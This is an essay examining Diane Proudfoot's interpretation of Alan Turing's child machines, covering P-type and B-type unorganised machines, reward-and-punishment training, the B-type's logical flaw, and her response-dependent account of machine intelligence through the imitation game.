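# Diane Proudfoot on Alan Turing's child machines and the education of machines

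## Turing's child machine as Proudfoot presents it

A child machine is a simple machine meant to become intelligent through education, as a human child does. The idea comes from Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who in 1936 described the universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right instructions. Turing wanted a quicker way to build a thinking machine than writing the program of an adult mind line by line, so he proposed writing the program of a child's mind, which he hoped would be short, and then teaching it.

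Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, has long treated this proposal as a serious research programme. Her account begins with *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996). She continued it in two papers of 2013 and 2014, on Turing's test and on his use of the word "emotional", and in two chapters of *The Turing Guide* (2017). Chapter 28 covers his concept of intelligence, and chapter 30, *Child machines*, is her fullest treatment of the child machine.

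### The proposal and its dates

Turing developed the idea in stages between 1947 and about 1951, and Proudfoot's chapter moves freely among them. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* page, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. His subject was the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Such a machine could learn by altering its own instructions. After enough such changes, it would resemble a pupil who owed a lot to his master but "had added much more by his own work".

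Turing wrote the report "Intelligent Machinery" for the Laboratory in July and August 1948. It was nominally an account of a sabbatical year in Cambridge, and it was not published until 1968. In it he already proposed starting with a machine that has very little capacity for elaborate operations or for obeying orders, then applying "appropriate interference, mimicking education" until it gives definite reactions to certain commands. Turing used "interference" for any outside influence that changes how a machine works, including education.

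The phrase "child machine" came two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the October issue of *Mind*. The paper also introduced the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being by their written answers. Turing returned to the recipe in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, which Copeland, in his edition *The Essential Turing*, dates to about 1951. There he proposed starting with "a comparatively simple machine" and giving it a suitable range of "experience" to turn it into one that could deal with far more contingencies.

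Proudfoot quotes the 1948 passage about a machine of little capacity and adds that Turing called this machine a "child machine". The phrase comes from his 1950 paper, but she has good reason to apply it to the 1948 machine. Turing wrote in 1950 that he had "done some experiments with one such child machine", which Copeland and Proudfoot identify as a P-type, a machine from the 1948 report whose incomplete program is filled in by "pleasure" and "pain" inputs.

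### The notebook and the infant cortex

In 1950 Turing proposed starting with a child machine because he calculated that writing the whole program directly would be slow. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the lower figure, thought that most of the storage was used to keep visual impressions, and would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10⁹. They could therefore write the program directly "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but Turing wanted a faster method.

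Turing said that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer could supply the first and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". (Mechanism and writing are nearly the same thing here, since what one writes into a computer's store determines what the computer does.) Turing hoped that the notebook starts with so little writing that a programmer could reproduce it quickly. The work would then shift to the teacher, who should expect to spend about as much effort as on a human child. He gave no evidence that the newborn brain holds little mechanism, and if it holds a lot, this approach saves the programmer less work.

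Turing allowed that the child machine could be as simple as possible, but it need not start blank, and one could instead build in "a complete system of logical inference". In his example of the second approach, the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It also contains the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. It derives the order itself from these two propositions, and it is built to act on any order it classes as well established.

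Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

Turing gave another picture of the infant in his 1948 report, where he supposed that the infant's cortex starts out as an unorganised machine and that "suitable interfering training" can turn it into a universal machine or something close to one. An unorganised machine, in this first sense, is one put together largely at random from standard parts. His simplest example was a network of two-state units, each taking its inputs from two randomly chosen units. A modified version, the B-type, could be trained. He found the hypothesis biologically attractive because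 producing a random network does not require a very complex system of genes.

Proudfoot presents the notebook and the cortex as parts of one view, and in both, heredity supplies little and training the rest. But a random network, unlike a blank page, is active from the start, and training has to organise its activity. Turing's goal also changed. Proudfoot writes that he wanted an unorganised machine that training could turn into a universal machine, which is right for 1948. In 1950 he took the universal machine for granted, since the child machine would be a program inside a digital computer, and he wanted its education to produce a good player of the imitation game.

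### The analogy with evolution

The experimenter must still choose the child machine's initial structure, and Turing did not expect the first choice to be right. The experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another and compares the results. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Selection thus changes the design from one machine to the next, in addition to the changes that education makes to each machine as it learns.

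Turing hoped that the search for a good child machine would go faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing still thought it wise to put a random element into the machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he thought randomness would help with the search. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can work upwards from 51 or draw numbers at random, which saves keeping track of what one has tried. The example is a poor one, since only 81 fits. The systematic search reaches it at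 the thirty-first try, while random drawing takes about 150 tries on average. Turing's argument needs a problem with many solutions, and he thought that satisfying a teacher was such a problem.

### With a body or without

In 1948 Turing considered building the pupil a complete body by replacing every part of a man with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and an electronic brain. He thought the result would be immense, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. The machine should be free to "roam the countryside" to have a chance of finding things out for itself, but this would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Proudfoot reports that some colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory said he was going to "infest the countryside" with a robot that lived on "twigs and scrap iron". Turing thought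 this approach was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he dropped it as "too slow and impracticable".

Turing preferred to see what he could do with a "brain" that had almost no body, and at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. Without hands, feet or a need to eat, it would spend its time mostly on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. For chess it needed only "eyes" that could distinguish the positions on a special board, and a way to announce its moves. He expected such a machine to do well at cryptography. He considered learning languages the most human of the activities he had in mind, but he doubted that the machine could do it, because languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

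By 1950 Turing was more hopeful about language. At the end of his 1950 paper he considered starting with an abstract activity like chess, or giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that "both approaches should be tried". Neither requires a robot that can walk. The machine in the paper has no legs, so it cannot be asked to go and fill the coal scuttle, and it may have no eyes. This did not much concern Turing, who cited Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

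Proudfoot asks whether a child machine should be a disembodied brain or a humanoid robot that roams the countryside, and reports that Turing suggested pursuing both. This conflates two texts. When Turing advised trying both approaches in 1950, he meant chess and English. He described the roaming robot in 1948 and set it aside in the same report, as Proudfoot says later in the chapter. She also writes that he was probably the first person to recommend robots as the route to thinking machines. He described that route and thought it would work, but he recommended the brain without a body.

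### Learning, jokes and neglect

Proudfoot's central claim is that learning is, for Turing, the key to intelligence. The 1947 lecture supports her, and so does the return of the theme in each of the later texts. She goes further when she writes that, in Turing's view, a child of either kind, human or machine, "becomes intelligent only through education". On machines he was more guarded. In the talk of about 1951 he called education "in practice" essential to producing a reasonably intelligent machine "within a reasonably short space of time", and his sum with the sixty programmers assumes that a machine with no schooling at all could play the imitation game, given fifty years of typing. In these passages education is the affordable way to machine intelligence, which is a weaker claim than that it is the only way. (His 1948 remarks on "initiative", the trying of new things unprompted, tie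 intelligence and learning more closely.)

She also holds that Turing meant the proposal seriously, although he often joked about it. In 1950 he said that one could not send the machine to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it", and in the later talk he wanted to entrust it to "some highly competent schoolmaster". Proudfoot calls such remarks tongue-in-cheek and contrasts them with his real plan of research. The evidence supports her. Turing had tried to train a P-type by hand, with a person following the machine's rules on paper, when the only electronic stored-program computer was a tiny prototype at Manchester. Once he could get a computer, he planned to simulate unorganised machines on it, program "teaching policies" into it as well, and after a long run break in "as a kind of 'inspector of schools'". The remark about the schoolmaster also had a technical purpose,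 since Turing wanted him to know nothing detailed about the machine's inner workings. In the 1950 paper he had observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

Proudfoot claims that researchers now trying to build robots with the abilities of infants have neglected their field's roots in Turing's work. Copeland and Proudfoot had earlier documented a similar neglect of his trainable networks, which they attributed to Turing's lukewarm interest in publication. The other British pioneers of computing with neuron-like units did not mention these networks, and Frank Rosenblatt, the American inventor of an early trainable network called the perceptron, seems never to have heard of them. But work that nobody had read can only be a forerunner of what came later, and "roots" suggests a line of descent. The case for descent is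 stronger for the child machine, which Turing described in a famous paper and which some British programmers of the 1950s and 1960s took up directly from him.

### Heffernan's objection

Teresa Heffernan, who works on fiction and AI at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, finds the idea of a child machine misguided. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan 2023) describes Turing as fantasising about "birthing" one. Heffernan accuses him of treating human intelligence as merely a mechanical process, and argues that he read Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) too literally. In the novel, a people destroy their machines because they fear the machines will evolve and take over. Butler said he had meant the argument about machines evolving as an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". Turing listed the novel in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, and cited it in a talk of about 1951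 when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control.

The complaint about fiction applies much more to that prediction than to the child machine. Turing's case for educating a machine relies on a calculation about storage, the schooling of children and a guess about the cortex, and Proudfoot can explain it in full without mentioning Butler. Turing's evolutionary analogy applies Darwin to machines, as Butler's characters do, but an experimenter does the selecting, so the machines don't evolve by themselves. The word "birthing" is Heffernan's. Turing wrote about programming and teaching, and early in the 1950 paper he expressly excluded "men born in the usual manner" from the machines he would discuss.

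In *Mothers of AI?*, a 2022 conference paper, Heffernan sides with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not "originate anything". Heffernan thinks Lovelace had recognised the limits of machines bound by rules. The learning machine is part of Turing's reply to Lovelace. He argued that if its teacher cannot follow what goes on inside it, it is strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

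Heffernan's charge of mechanism has more force, and Proudfoot does less to meet it. She does show that Turing saw human beings as social. In 1948 he wrote that a man is "in frequent communication with other men" and that interference of this kind is the rule. She also stresses that he made intelligence depend partly on how observers respond. Neither point addresses the premise that a child's mind is a mechanism which education adjusts. Turing supported that premise with little more than an image of stripping mechanical skins from the mind, like the skins of an onion, in search of the real mind, and perhaps finding nothing in the last one. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief". Proudfoot adds no argument of her own, but accepts the comparison with a child and asks how far anyone has got in building a child machine.

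## Reward and punishment as training signals

In his 1948 report, Turing described two kinds of unorganised machine that a teacher could train: the P-type, through "pleasure" and "pain" signals, and the B-type, through switches on its connections. He trained a P-type on paper but never trained a B-type, and his claim about what a B-type could learn was wrong.

### How a P-type learns

Turing thought that a child's training depends largely on "a system of rewards and punishments". Proudfoot explains that he designed the P-type to test whether two inputs, one for reward and one for punishment, would be enough to organise a machine. The P-type is a modified version of the Turing machine, the abstract computer he described in his 1936 paper. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table lists what it does in each. Much of the table is blank at the start.

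Copeland and Proudfoot simplify Turing's example to a table with five states. Each state has an external action, A or B, and a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines the next state. Only the control symbols can be missing. When the machine reaches a state without a control symbol, it picks 0 or 1 at random, enters it tentatively and carries on. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. The trainer can send either signal at any time, and training ends when every state has a permanent entry.

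| State | Control symbol | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none yet | A |
| 2 | 0, permanent | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | none yet | A |
| 5 | 1, permanent | B |

Doubling the number of the present state, adding 1 if the control symbol is 1, and taking the remainder on division by 5 gives the next state.

If the machine starts in state 2, it does B and, since its control symbol is 0, moves to state 4. There it does A and finds no control symbol, so it draws one at random. If it draws 0, it goes to state 3 (8 leaves a remainder of 3), does B, and returns to state 2 (7 leaves a remainder of 2). It then cycles through states 2, 4 and 3, repeating the output B, A, B. If it draws 1, it stays in state 4 (9 leaves a remainder of 4) and does A forever.

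Suppose that the trainer wants B, A, B, and the machine has drawn 1. The trainer sends a pain signal, which cancels the bad entry in state 4. It also cancels the tentative 1 in state 3, which the desired pattern requires and the machine has not yet used. The machine now needs two lucky draws instead of one, and the chance of getting both is one in four.

Pleasure signals are as indiscriminate as pain signals, and their mistakes are worse because they can't be undone. If the trainer sends a pleasure signal while the machine is stuck in state 4, it will stay stuck. The learner has to work out which of its many choices earned the reward or penalty, which machine learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. A trainer who could read the table could avoid this problem by sending pleasure as soon as the machine drew 0 for state 4, before it drew anything for state 3. But the schoolmaster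 Turing later wanted would not know the machine's inner workings, and so could not time the signals this way.

### How the experiment went

Turing wanted to organise a P-type into a universal machine. He thought this was probably possible with the machine as it stood, but not easy. He succeeded on paper after giving it an external memory, a tape on which it could move left and right and write 0 or 1. He admitted that a P-type with such a memory starts with considerably more organisation than a random network like the A-type. His success is therefore weak evidence that education can turn a machine with very little initial organisation into a universal machine.

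Turing was not happy with the method, which he called "perhaps a little disappointing" and thought too unlike the way one teaches a child. According to Proudfoot, it included letting the machine run under continuous pain. Under the P-type's rules, continuous pain stops any tentative entry from lasting, so the machine keeps drawing at random wherever its table is incomplete. Copeland and Proudfoot add that the method required a good deal of intelligence from the trainer. They conclude that the experiments failed as a search for the "teaching policies" that Turing hoped to program into a computer. He started on methods closer to human education, but gave up because the work was "altogether too laborious at present". Rouly quotes this remark in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*.

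Turing sounded more positive in 1950, when he wrote that he had taught a child machine "a few things". He did not say what they were, and in the same sentence he conceded that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Proudfoot says that his attempts to teach a child machine were frustrated, and quotes his remark that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

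### Learning a poem by blows

Turing thought that rewards and punishments could only be part of teaching. His example in 1950 was "Casabianca", Felicia Hemans's poem about a boy on a burning ship, which British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", "would probably feel very sore indeed" by the end. A reward or a punishment answers at most one yes-or-no question, so a pupil with no other source of information cannot learn more than the number of signals allows, and a poem contains far more than a teacher could convey this way.

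The P-type therefore needs other inputs, which Turing called "sense stimuli". The teacher uses them to communicate "unemotionally", meaning without pleasure or pain. The order to do one's homework, in Turing's 1950 paper, is an example. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, infers that pleasure and pain are the "emotional" channel. She distinguishes this use of the word from two others in Turing's writings. He described intelligence as an "emotional concept", and he dismissed some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional", by which he meant irrational.

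### Signal and feeling

Turing wrote that his definitions of pleasure and pain "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Proudfoot builds on this remark, arguing that one can replace all of his talk of pleasure and pain with technical descriptions, "without remainder". A pain signal, for example, is a cancellation instruction.

For the P-type this is convincing, because the rules above describe everything the signals do. A person with pencil and rubber can carry them out, and the machine would behave the same way if the signals were called "cancel" and "confirm". This shows that the signals can work without feeling, but not that machines cannot feel, and Proudfoot does not claim otherwise. She points out that Turing rejected one argument against machine feelings because it leads to solipsism (the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind), but that he never claimed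 a machine could be conscious. He also refused to reassure people that some human characteristic would always be beyond imitation. In her view, it is therefore up to the doubters to give their arguments.

Proudfoot is less consistent about what Turing meant by "pleasure" and "pain". In 2014 she writes that he used the words in their ordinary human sense, but as a joke. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, describe "pain" as simply his term for a signal that cancels an instruction, which would make it a purely technical term. The Casabianca joke fits the first reading, since the child is sore only if blows hurt, while the rules of the P-type fit the second. Turing may well have moved between the two senses without caring which he was using.

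Proudfoot counts "pleasure" and "pain" among the "wishful mnemonics" that the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about in 1976, names that imply a program does more than it really does. She says it is unclear whether researchers who now speak of a machine's pleasure signals mean reinforcement or an actual feeling. At worst, researchers who use emotional vocabulary carelessly assume an answer to the question of whether machines can have emotions without arguing for it.

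In an earlier paper, *Anthropomorphism and AI* (2011), Proudfoot listed Turing's schoolroom remarks as early examples of make-believe in AI. She worried that researchers who treat machines as if they had minds become poor judges of whether the machines are intelligent. In the 2015 paper she repeats the worry and calls some of Turing's descriptions "extravagantly anthropomorphic", but excuses them as jokes. These verdicts are compatible, because people can make believe while knowing that they are doing it. Still, a joke can affect the judgment of the person who makes it. The best evidence that this did not happen to Turing is his own account of the experiment, since he reported that the lessons went badly even though he had cast himself as the schoolmaster.

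### The B-type and its flaw

The B-type is a modified A-type, the random network that Turing thought was about the simplest model of a nervous system. Each unit in an A-type outputs 0 if both of its inputs were 1 the moment before, and 1 otherwise. Logicians call this operation NAND ("not and"), and every other logical operation can be built from it. An A-type with the right wiring can therefore compute any function of 0s and 1s, but a trainer has no convenient way to change the wiring.

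Turing's answer was to put a small device on every connection, made of three more units of the same kind. Two of these units together store a setting. In one setting, the device inverts the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the other, it always sends a 1, which in effect disables the connection. Training consists of choosing the settings. Turing claimed that with suitable settings, and enough units and time, B-types would do "any required job", and that one could even become a universal machine. He gave no proof, saying that a proof lay too far outside his main argument.

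Copeland and Proudfoot found that the claim is false. They call this "reasonably obvious" and suggest trying to design a B-type that computes exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To see why it can't be done, call the signals on a unit's two incoming connections x and y:

- If both devices invert, the unit receives not-x and not-y, and its output is x OR y.
- If one device inverts and the other sends 1, the output is a copy of the inverted device's original signal, x or y.
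- If both devices send 1, the output is 0.

In all of these cases, raising an input from 0 to 1 can never lower the output from 1 to 0, so the same is true of any network of such units, however large. But exclusive-or requires the output to fall from 1 to 0 when x is 1 and y rises from 0 to 1. Teuscher and Sanchez came to the same conclusion in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*. They describe a B-type unit with its links as just an OR gate and note that it cannot compute even NOT.

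Copeland and Proudfoot's repair puts two of Turing's devices in series on each connection. The two inversions cancel, so the signal can pass unchanged, and a unit whose connections are all in this mode is an ordinary NAND unit again. They said in 1996 that this was their own idea and that Turing's paper gave no clue to his. However, in the abstract of the same article they wrote that training can fit an unorganised machine for any task a Turing machine can carry out, without mentioning a repair. In her 2017 chapter, Proudfoot also reports Turing's claim that a large enough B-type can become a universal machine, without adding that she and Copeland had found it to be false.

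Craig Webster, who had helped to write a B-type simulator for Copeland and Proudfoot, argues in *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* (2001) that the repair is redundant, because it adds six units to a connection to achieve what a plain connection already does. He would leave some connections plain and put Turing's original device on the rest. This takes fewer units and no new structure, but a trainer cannot switch off a plain connection, so someone has to decide which ones to leave plain. Teuscher and Sanchez add a single inverting unit to Turing's device, which keeps every connection trainable with four extra units per connection.

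Webster's more serious charge is that Copeland and Proudfoot, in a 1999 article in *Scientific American* and on their website, showed connections with a "pass unchanged" mode and presented them as Turing's. Turing's own device has no such mode. He wrote that it passes signals "with the interchange of 0 and 1". If Webster describes the article correctly, it credits Turing with a repair he never made, and readers would not learn that his design had failed.

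Webster also catches a mistake in the 1996 paper. Copeland and Proudfoot say that a device alternates between its two modes only if something keeps changing its setting, but Turing had listed alternation as a condition the device can be in on its own. Its two units each invert the other's last state, so they hold steady if they start out different and flip together at every moment if they start out alike. Webster is right, but Turing's claim still fails, because the alternation does not depend on the input and the unit is still limited at any given moment to OR, copying or 0.

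### Later ways of training

Even a repaired B-type needs a way to find good settings, and Turing didn't have one. A network of 100 units has 200 connections with two settings each, which gives 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, far too many to try in turn. Webster, in *Unorganized machines and the brain*, recommends a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of networks on a task and breeds the next generation mainly from the best. Turing had mentioned this kind of search. Teuscher and Sanchez used it to train a 100-unit network of their own repaired type to sort twenty dot patterns into Xs and Os. They evolved the wiring for 200 generations before searching the settings, and found that training generally fails if the wiring is bad. Only the simpler problems they tried could be solved in a reasonable time.

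Copeland and Proudfoot point to Turing's lack of adjustable weights. In most later networks, each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure changes the weights a little at a time, so the network can move smoothly towards the behaviour the trainer wants. A B-type switch is either on or off, and flipping it is what they call "a savage all-or-nothing shift". They found no sign that Turing had considered weights. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network with adjustable weights in 1954, the year Turing died. Copeland and Proudfoot's explanation is a good one, and it also applies to the P-type, whose entries go straight from tentative to permanent or back to blank. But it is incomplete, because modern training procedures also calculate how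 much each weight contributed to the error. This addresses the credit assignment problem, which Turing's signals left to chance.

Rouly makes the comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He built P-types in software and hardware to control simulated and robotic mice that had to find food. He replaced the human trainer with the mouse's own needs, so that a reduction in hunger counted as pleasure, and he supplied a library of ready-made behaviours. In one test he ran 255 simulated mice that could follow the smell of food but could not learn, and all of them starved. Of 255 that had a P-type, most also failed, several did slightly better, and three learnt to stay near the food and survived until he stopped the run. Rouly argues that these three lived far too long for their survival to be due to chance. But a P-type begins with random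 choices, so the three may have happened to make good ones early and kept them. The test shows that a P-type can learn something useful, but not that it does so reliably.

Rouly himself calls the likeness to reinforcement learning "only qualitative". Both kinds of machine try things out and keep what a signal from outside favours. A typical reinforcement learning program, however, estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and revises its estimates after every trial. A P-type keeps no estimates, and once it has made an entry permanent it can't change its mind. (Rouly's article also bears out Proudfoot's point about wording. Twice he stops to translate his account into "less anthropomorphic language", and nothing in the engineering is lost.)

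Proudfoot's discussions of the P-type predate large language models, so the comparison here is not hers. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust how it answers. Turing's joke about "Casabianca" helps explain this order. In the first stage the text supplies the right answer at every word, so the model can learn a poem without having to guess it from rewards and penalties. It can already write fluently when the second stage begins, so the rewards only have to make some of its answers more likely than others. A P-type has to find its behaviour by random draws from the start. The first stage only loosely resembles Turing's "unemotional" channel, which he wanted for telling the machine things and giving it orders, whereas the model is simply corrected word by word. His "teaching policies" more closely resemble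 the second stage, where a program often scores the answers.

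## When an educated machine counts as intelligent

A machine that does only what its trainer taught it may be useful without being intelligent. Turing wanted an educated machine to be intelligent, and Proudfoot argues that whether it is depends partly on the people who deal with it.

### Discipline, initiative and growing up

In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. Discipline means following instructions reliably, and a universal machine is the extreme case. But he wrote that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called whatever else intelligence requires "initiative", and admitted that this would have to serve as a definition. The task was then to find out what initiative consists of in humans and copy it in machines.

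Turing gave the example of a university graduate who, after twenty years or more of contact with other people, has a large stock of standard routines and can try new combinations of them, vary them slightly and apply them in new ways. He thought it unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with such a person. Sterrett (2012), in *Bringing Up Turing's 'Child-Machine'*, points out that Turing's analogy expands from the human brain to "the human community as a whole", and discusses how upbringing affects a machine's ability to behave in ways that people might take for intelligent. Turing's example suggests one such effect, since other people know the routines the graduate starts from and can recognise a new use of them. If a machine had no such upbringing, they might be unable to tell its novelties from malfunctions.

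Turing expected that one could gradually allow a machine to make more "choices" or "decisions", until its behaviour followed from a few general principles. Once these were general enough, interference would no longer be necessary and the machine would have "grown up". *Turing and Free Will* (2017), by Proudfoot, quotes this as the aim of educating a child machine. In Turing's report, however, the passage describes what he called the direct method, which starts with a fully disciplined computer and adds initiative to it. His alternative was to start with an unorganised machine and introduce both together. The phrase "grown up" also suits a child machine, since its education would be finished when it no longer needed interference.

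In 1947 Turing compared a learning machine to a pupil who adds to what his master taught him. Once the machine had progressed beyond anything foreseen when it was given its original instructions, he felt that "one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". In 1948 he added that a teacher is pleased when a pupil discovers something, but "would not claim the results themselves unless he had actually communicated them".

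### Intelligence as an emotional concept

Why would one be "obliged" to regard such a machine as intelligent? Proudfoot's answer starts from the last section of the 1948 report, which Turing headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Her argument, which Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, develops at length, has five steps:

1. Turing held that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties. This is what he meant by an emotional concept.
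2. Philosophers now call such a concept response-dependent. Colour is the usual example: a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. On this view, looking red is part of being red and not just evidence of it.
3. No property that a thing has independently of observers is therefore enough to make it intelligent.
4. Computation is a property of this kind. As Proudfoot had noted in 2014, which function a machine computes does not depend on anyone's reaction to it.
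5. Computation alone is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Proudfoot reads Turing as holding that the brain is computational but the mind is not. Many philosophers credit him with the opposite view, that thinking is a kind of computation.

The weakest step is from 1 to 2. Turing wrote about what we *regard* as intelligent, and people can regard things wrongly. The philosopher Peter Millican takes him to be warning against prejudice. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, replies that this reading conflicts with the imitation game, in which the machine succeeds precisely when the observer imagines intelligence in it. She also points out that Turing went straight from this passage to "a little experiment on these lines", his first version of the game, in which a poor chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is another poor player or a person working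 through a chess program on paper.

This experiment measures the player's reaction, but it could also be used to show how easily people imagine intelligence where there is none. The 1950 paper is better evidence for Proudfoot, because in it Turing called success in the game a "criterion for 'thinking'". Her reading also explains why he hid the contestants, made one of them human and asked the machine to deceive. If he had cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have given it problems to solve.

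### The formula for the imitation game

A response-dependent account has to specify normal observers and normal conditions, and Proudfoot finds both in the imitation game. In her formula, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with unrestricted questions.

"Average" means that the interrogator is not an expert on machines, not that the public votes, since Turing thought it "absurd" to look for the answer in a Gallup poll. Unrestricted questions can cover almost any field of human endeavour, which defeats simple chatbots with stock replies. "In the actual world" excludes a machine that looks up a stored answer to every possible conversation, which is logically possible but far too large to exist. Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, similarly said in a 1952 radio discussion that their computer could in principle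 analyse every variation in chess, but would need thousands of millions of years.

To appear intelligent in Turing's test, the machine must fool interrogators at least as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman in the game Turing used to introduce the test. This standard is demanding because a machine can impress everyone with its intelligence and still be recognizable as a machine.

The formula gives only a sufficient condition for intelligence, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test. This leaves a gap in Proudfoot's case against computation. If passing the test is one way to qualify as intelligent, running the right program might be another. To rule that out, she needs the stronger claim that nothing is intelligent unless it would produce a suitable reaction in a suitable observer. The comparison with colour supplies this claim.

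Even the stronger claim would make little difference to which machines count as intelligent. Two machines that run the same program at the same speed give the same answers, so if one can pass the test, so can the other. Proudfoot's dispute with the computational view is mainly about what *makes* a machine intelligent.

### The teacher as observer

Proudfoot extends this account to education through Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing. In the 1940s and 1950s, many writers took free will to mean being the true source of one's actions, so Proudfoot treats the objection as a denial that machines can act freely. Turing considered a variant, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him very often, though he admitted this was largely because he calculated carelessly. Proudfoot accepts that such surprises prove nothing about the machine,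 but Turing promised to return to the objection when he discussed learning machines.

In Proudfoot's view, Turing described the surprises that count towards a machine's intelligence, which occur when the machine does something interesting that its teacher had not anticipated. In a 1951 broadcast, he said that if a program led to such a result, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something".

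Proudfoot turns this into a second formula. A computer is the ultimate origin of its actions if, in the actual world, it appears so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience. The teacher stands in for the normal observer, and the teaching supplies the normal conditions. "Average" here refers only to the schoolmaster's ignorance of the machine's inner workings, not to his skill. The two formulas give an educated machine two judges: a teacher for whether its actions are its own, and an interrogator for whether it is intelligent. (Turing's 1947 pupil nearly merges the two questions, because he took its unforeseen progress as a sign of intelligence.)

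The machine does not need to be random. If a roulette wheel chose its actions, it could have acted differently, but only because the wheel could have stopped elsewhere. Turing said he would not himself describe a computer with a random element as having free will. He also thought a fully determined machine could look random to anyone who did not know its construction, for example if it used the digits of π to make its choices.

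### Experts and devoted teachers

Turing accepted that one man might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had "found out the rules of its behaviour", did not. Taken literally, this means a machine could lose its intelligence, at least for one observer, when that observer studies its program. Proudfoot's formula avoids this by excluding the expert's reaction, much as a theory of colour excludes the reactions of colour-blind people. But unlike a colour-blind person, who sees less than other people, the expert knows more, which makes the parallel uncomfortable.

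Also, if the public learnt to spot a certain machine, average interrogators would stop mistaking it for a person, and it would pass one year and fail the next without having changed. Proudfoot could reply that one pass is enough, since failing proves nothing. But the machine would then count as intelligent only because the people who first met it were inexperienced. Turing was less worried about the teacher, who he thought might still be able "to some extent to predict his pupil's behaviour". Parents can often predict their children's behaviour too, without concluding that the children are unintelligent.

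The teacher is also more exposed than the interrogator to anthropomorphism, which Proudfoot thinks may be the biggest source of bias in judging machines. She values the imitation game because it controls for this bias. The interrogator questions a machine and a human being without seeing either, and wants to avoid the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person. The teacher knows which pupil is the machine and has no child alongside for comparison. The teacher has also put a great deal of work into the lessons, and Turing asked for someone "interested in the project".

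Keeping the teacher ignorant of the machine's design can make this worse. If the designer builds in a clever trick without telling the teacher, the trick will surprise the teacher, who will credit the machine with the designer's idea, the mistake Lovelace warned against. The teacher's advantage over an interrogator is knowing what the lessons contained, since nobody can tell whether a pupil has gone beyond the lessons without knowing what was in them. A better judge would know the lessons but have no stake in the pupil, and would compare its work with children's work without knowing which was which.

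### Copeland and Wheeler

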